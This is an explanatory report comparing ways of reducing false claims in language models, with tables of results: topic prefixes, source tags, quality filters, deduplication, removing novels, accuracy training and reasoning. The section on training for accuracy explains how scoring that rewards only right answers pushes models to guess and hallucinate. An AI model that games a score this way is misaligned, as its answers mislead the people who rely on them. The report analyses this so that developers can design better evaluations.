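They further trained a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia, with or without the article titles, and had it continue short prompts. They then measured how many names in the continuations were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. They also used a separate model to measure how many continuations were entailed by a sentence from Wikipedia.

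| Further training | Names missing from the article | Continuations that Wikipedia supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Wikipedia | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with topic prefixes | 27.6% | 8.7% |

More text from a reliable source didn't help by itself. Adding the titles cut the share of wrong names by about a third, which suggests that the model had been mixing up facts about different subjects. But Wikipedia still supported slightly fewer of the continuations than before the extra training. The check on names can also miss false sentences. "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" would pass, because his Wikipedia article mentions Kenya as his father's country.

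Lee and colleagues point out that they tested facts about particular people and things, whereas TruthfulQA tests misconceptions. Their results therefore don't show that topic prefixes correct myths.

### Source tags

A source tag can lower the loss by giving the model information that it would otherwise have to infer from style.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple version of this by training models on biographies of invented people and estimating how many bits of information each model had stored. A model could store about one bit per parameter if each fact appeared 100 times in training. When the researchers added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, capacity fell to a twentieth of that, but it fell only by half if they also put a special token in front of every useful document.

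The researchers didn't tell the model that the marked documents were valuable, so it must have learned this from the text. But the people in the biographies were invented, so the model can't have learned anything about truth from the marker, only which documents were worth memorizing. A group of websites that keeps repeating the same conspiracy theory could also be worth memorizing in this sense.

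In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained on real web pages with the site's name in front of each one. The loss covered only the page's tokens, so the model could use the site's name without having to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10% of training, since most people would use the model without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The researchers then tried other labels.

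| Text in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Name of the site | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real names, so the label only had to show which pages belonged together. This matches the experiments in which models learned to make more use of definitions with a "good" tag, which was also a random string. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups, or may just organize its knowledge better without learning which groups are good, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

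Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2 to 38.5, equivalent to about 27 more correct answers out of 817. The researchers trained each model only once. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8, so most of this gain could come from learning more in general.

Site names in the prompt can also affect the finished model's performance. On a test of common knowledge, the tagged model scored 54.7% with no site name, 60.9% with the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with the message board 4chan. Invented names that suited the test also raised scores slightly. The model seems to have connected site names with different ways of writing, though part of the gain could come from a trivia site resembling a quiz.

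### Where tags stop helping

Later experiments disagree about which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that page addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic and format labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels could also speed up training if they were detailed enough. Gao and colleagues' results fit this, since labels like "org" gave only half the improvement that full site names did. In *Beyond URLs*, combining two helpful labels didn't help further, perhaps because both led the model to form similar groups.

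Tags can also make a model worse. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a document from a short piece of it. The tags had already supplied those properties during training, so the models had less need to learn to infer them from the text. This matters for assistants because a typical question is short and has no tag.

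Leaving the tags out towards the end of training is meant to prevent this problem. Gao and colleagues' model scored higher on average than an ordinary model when its training included this final stage, and lower, at 50.3, when it didn't. But the average doesn't show whether the model had become as good as an ordinary one at inferring who wrote a text.

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without the address, country and continent in front. They asked each question for two countries and counted how often the model preferred the right answer in both cases. All the models compared here received the country and continent in the prompt, so only the training differed.

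| Size of model | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The tags helped, but a larger model helped much more, and even the best model failed on three quarters of the pairs. The task resembles separating fiction from fact, because in both a model has to connect each answer with the setting in which it is correct. If models often fail at this for countries, a tag that identifies a novel may not be enough for them to keep its events separate from real ones.

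Developers already train large models on tagged documents. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), they put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each document. The model first learned to predict these tags along with the text. The developers later removed the tags from the loss, assuming the model had already learned to use them. The content types include "Book" and "Web", neither of which separates novels from nonfiction.

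Site names have a similar limitation. The *Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's invented story "Jimmy's World", and a tag with the newspaper's name would have made it look more reliable. The name of an obscure fringe site appears too rarely for the model to learn much about it. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, about 35% of the text came from sites with roughly 100 documents or fewer. People can also forge tags. If developers put the source in a line at the top of each document, a dishonest publisher could begin its articles with a similar line naming Wikipedia, unless the developers remove the forged line.

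### Quality filters

Developers can also change the training text. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so removing documents changes the probabilities it learns. Suppose 60 documents repeat the myth about why astronauts float and 40 give the correct explanation. A filter that keeps half of the correct documents and a quarter of the others leaves 20 correct documents and 15 that repeat the myth, so the correct explanation becomes more common. If the filter keeps half of each, the myth remains more common, by 30 documents to 20. Filtering shifts the model toward the correct explanation only if it removes false documents at a higher rate than true ones.

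Most filters don't directly check whether a document's claims are true. Godey, Antoun and colleagues built their own filter for the French and English models described in *GAPERON* (2025). They had a large language model rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. The criteria included factual reliability, clarity, grammar and depth. But the large model had to judge reliability from the document and its own training. If it had learned a misconception, it could give a high rating to a page that repeated it. The classifier also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it would have missed an error or a correction further down.

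Godey and colleagues then tested what different filters select for. They hid 35 exam questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents and used four classifiers to rank them all. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects; GSM8K, a set of school math problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The classifier behind the DCLM web corpus ranked all 25 questions from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only that 5% would raise these questions' share of the documents from 0.025% to 0.5%. The classifier's creators trained it to recognize chatbot-style exchanges and clear explanations from a forum, which look a lot like exam questions with worked answers. Godey and colleagues' own classifier didn't rank the exam questions especially high.

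This shows that a filter can give documents high scores because of their format. It doesn't show that the filter ranks false answers above correct ones, because the hidden documents all had correct answers. A direct test would hide each question twice, once with the correct answer and once with an equally well-written wrong one. If both versions ranked in the top 5%, the filter would be measuring something other than truth.

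The finding also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, which had been filtered with the DCLM classifier, compared with 1% in its predecessor's. Some matches were generic questions that could appear anywhere. Models generally did better on the matching questions, even models from other developers, so these questions may also have been easier or more widely available. Still, when a filter seems to make a model more knowledgeable, part of the improvement may come from test questions that the filter kept in the training data.

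Their own filter had the opposite result. Models trained with it wrote text that another language model rated as better, but they scored lower than similar models on benchmarks. What counts as "quality" therefore depends on what developers train the filter to recognize.

A simpler filter can remove evidence about what kind of text a document is. C4, an older web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that this rule removed headings. It would also have removed a banner reading "Satire" while keeping the satirical story underneath.

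Explicitly sorting web pages by topic and format lets developers choose how much of each kind to include. Gao and colleagues and Godey and colleagues both cite work by Alexander Wettig and others showing that quality filters already change this mix indirectly. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, favors science, academic writing and encyclopedic articles, which resemble common benchmarks. Even with explicit sorting, "academic writing about geology" would include both the 1935 textbook that rejects continental drift and the 1985 one that accepts it.

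### Deduplication

Removing copies should stop one report from counting many times. Before Godey and colleagues used their English corpus, its creators had removed near-copies across 99 snapshots of the web, which reduced it by 80%. For French pages, Godey and colleagues did this themselves with a method called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of overlapping 13-word sequences and estimates how many of them two documents share. With their settings, the probability of identifying two documents as near-copies is

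$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{16}$$

where *s* is the number of sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. The probability is about 95% when *s* is 0.8 and 6% when it is 0.5.

Suppose a forum user copies a 400-word article about the bushfires and changes "charged" to "arrested" in one place. The copy has a similarity of 0.94 to the original, so the method will almost certainly treat the two as duplicates and keep only one, regardless of which is accurate. In the arson experiment, this difference in wording determined whether models generated the claim that people had been arrested. A fully rewritten article would share almost no 13-word sequences with the original, so both would stay in the corpus.

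Developers may also restore removed copies. The creators of the English corpus recommend repeating each surviving document according to how many copies it had on the web, and Godey and colleagues followed this advice to avoid losing valuable text. This assumes that people copy good pages more often. Truth discovery methods instead give less weight to sources that probably copied others. But removing every copy can leave a rare fact in only one document, which makes a model more likely to get it wrong.

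### What removing novels would cost

A developer might consider leaving novels out of the training data, since they could teach a model about events that never happened. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on two billion words of Wikipedia and novels. They then hid words in passages that were in neither version's training data.

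| Training text | Correct on Wikipedia | Correct on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Three quarters Wikipedia, one quarter novels | 63% | 66% |

Leaving out the novels raised the model's score on Wikipedia by two percentage points and lowered its score on novels by twelve. The gain may not mean that fiction did any harm, because the version without novels also had 500 million more words of Wikipedia in its training data.

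The version trained with novels was better at predicting some words, even on Wikipedia. These included pronouns such as "she" and "them", words about thoughts and speech such as "know", "want" and "say", and words about possibility such as "could" and "would". Such words help readers keep track of who believes what, and a model needs them to separate "the landings were faked" from "he wanted her to say the landings were faked". The experiment didn't test this directly, but it suggests that removing fiction could weaken a skill that helps a model recognize when a text contains a claim its author isn't making.

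The same version did worse on some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie, possibly because novels give such names to many different characters.

Removing novels from the training data also didn't stop the model from generating false claims. Roland and So's Wikipedia-only version generated text in which British India held elections for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, in 1902. The Lok Sabha first met in 1952. The version trained with novels mostly generated dialogue and descriptions of people's thoughts, which few readers would mistake for history. The Wikipedia-only version's text is arguably more misleading because its false claims are written in the style of an encyclopedia.

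BERT is small and old, and the researchers measured how well it predicted words, not whether it could tell fiction from fact. Training two modern models, one with fiction and one without, and asking both about Sherlock Holmes would be more informative. A model trained without novels might have trouble recognizing a story in a user's prompt, since it would have seen few examples.

Books already make up a smaller share of large open corpora than they used to. According to Freeburg, they made up about 15% of The Pile in 2020 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has no separate source of books. The decline covers books of all kinds, and many stories remain on ordinary web pages. Concern about truth may not be the reason for the decline. Godey and colleagues, for example, left out one collection of books because of copyright.

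### Training for accuracy after pretraining

Once pretraining is over, developers can change how a model answers without changing the original corpus. The simplest method involves no training at all. When a model writes text, a program usually picks each token at random from the most probable ones, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to some total, such as 0.9. Lee and colleagues made this total shrink as each sentence went on:

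$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

With *p* and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the total starts at 0.9, falls to 0.3 by the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 at the next sentence. The idea is that a sentence can begin in many acceptable ways, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" only a few continuations are true. Lowering the total in this way reduced the share of wrong names from 52.4% to 42.1%. Always choosing the most probable token reduced the share to 39.9%, but a third of the continuations then ended in repetition.

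Choosing more probable words helps reduce scattered errors, as a majority vote does, but it would also make the model repeat a common myth more consistently.

After adding topic prefixes to Wikipedia text, Lee and colleagues also left the first half of each sentence out of the loss, so that training concentrated on the second half, where most of the facts are. The share of continuations that Wikipedia supported doubled from 8.7% to 17.4%, and the share of wrong names fell from 27.6% to 23.6%. The model also repeated itself more and wrote less varied text. These were base models from 2022, and later assistants have gone through much more post-training.

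Reinforcement learning can reward accuracy directly, but the result depends on how developers score a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2026 that evaluating models only for accuracy encourages hallucination. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only if

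$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the model's expected score. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. For a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, even a penalty of a hundredth of a point makes "I don't know" the better answer.

This works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. A model that gives a misconception a probability of 0.9 will still state it under the three-point penalty. Training has to mark that answer as wrong, so someone has to know that it is. Even then, the improvement may not extend to a separate set of misconceptions, as with Alpaca, and corrections can make other answers worse, as in the game about capital cities.

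An answer key that only marks claims true or false can also teach the model the wrong behavior. If the key marks "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" as true, training rewards the model for leaving out that this holds only in the stories. If the key marks it as false, the model may learn to give wrong answers to quiz questions about the stories. The grader would have to accept "yes, in the stories" as the best answer. For an exaggeration, the grader would have to reward the weaker, accurate claim over both the exaggeration and a flat denial. On a contested claim, rewarding either side teaches the model the grader's opinion, so the grader would have to score how well the answer describes the disagreement.

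### Checking a claim by reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes test a claim using other things it has learned. The myth about why astronauts float is a good example. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 km, and the International Space Station orbits about 400 km above the surface. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's center, so its strength at the station, as a share of its strength on the ground, is

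$$\left(\frac{6371}{6371+400}\right)^2 \approx 0.89$$

Gravity is only 11% weaker at the astronauts' altitude, so distance can't be the reason they float. That figure follows from Earth's radius, the altitude and the law of gravity, which all appear in many documents unrelated to the myth that distance is the cause. A model can therefore reach the right answer even if most documents that explain why astronauts float give the wrong one.

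The check still relies on what the model learned in training. If a model used the false cube law from the experiment on implanted claims, it would get the wrong number, 0.83, but would still reject the myth. An error in another premise could reverse the conclusion.

Longer arguments give more chances for mistakes. If an argument has five independent steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, the whole argument is right about 77% of the time. That is a big improvement if the model would otherwise be right 40% of the time, but it is worse than recalling a fact that the model gets right 95% of the time. A model does best if it checks only when checking is likely to make its answer more accurate.

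In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above, reasoning worked best on the coin tosses, where the model only had to count information given in the prompt. Reasoning gave only partial protection against misleading prompts and didn't stop o3 from relying on fan fiction. It usually failed to remove implanted claims, perhaps because the model can use a claim it has learned as fact as a premise. Most of these experiments didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences between models may explain part of the results.

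Some claims can't be checked by reasoning alone. For example, a model couldn't use general knowledge about fires or Australian law to work out that, of the 183 people who faced legal action, police charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose. It would have to recall the police announcement or find it through a search. Reasoning could then help it notice that "legal action" covers more than arrests.

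On a contested claim, a model can write a complete-looking argument for either side. It can argue that minimum wages must eliminate jobs because employers hire fewer people when labor costs more, or that they need not because employers will raise prices instead. Each argument assumes an answer to the question that economists disagree about. Writing out the reasoning lets a reader see that assumption, but it doesn't show which assumption is right.

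### The approaches compared

In the table, E marks entries based on an experiment, and A marks entries based only on argument. Some of the experiments tested a narrower question than the column heading suggests.

| Approach | Fact | Fiction | Exaggeration | Fringe theory | Contested claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic prefixes | Fewer wrong names (E) | Could keep details with the right story (A) | Little help, since the names are already right (A) | Little help (A) | Little help (A) |
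| Source tags | Small gains in general knowledge (E) | Could identify sites that publish stories (A) | Little help when a reliable site exaggerates (A) | Could identify well-known fringe sites, but not obscure ones (A) | Could connect views with those who hold them (A) |
| Quality filters | Higher test scores, possibly helped by leaked questions (E) | May remove some stories and keep others without their labels (A) | Keep well-written exaggerations (A) | Keep well-written theories (A) | May remove the side that writes less formally (A) |
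| Deduplication | Can leave too few copies of rare facts (E) | Little effect (A) | May keep the exaggerated version and drop the original (A) | Removes exact copies but not rewritten ones (A) | Same as for fringe theories (A) |
| Removing novels | Slightly better prediction of Wikipedia (E) | Much worse prediction of novels (E) | Little effect (A) | Little effect (A) | Could make it harder to track who holds which view (A) |
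| Training for accuracy | More truthful answers on the tested subjects (E) | Helps if graders reward "in the stories" (A) | Helps if graders reward the weaker, accurate claim (A) | Fewer conspiracy theories (E) | Depends on how graders treat disagreement (A) |
| Reasoning | Makes right answers somewhat harder to dislodge (E) | Favors encyclopedias over fan fiction, but not reliably when fan fiction is the only source (E) | Helps if the model can find the original report (A) | Can expose conflicts with known facts (A), but often leaves implanted falsehoods in place (E) | Can show which assumptions people disagree about (A) |
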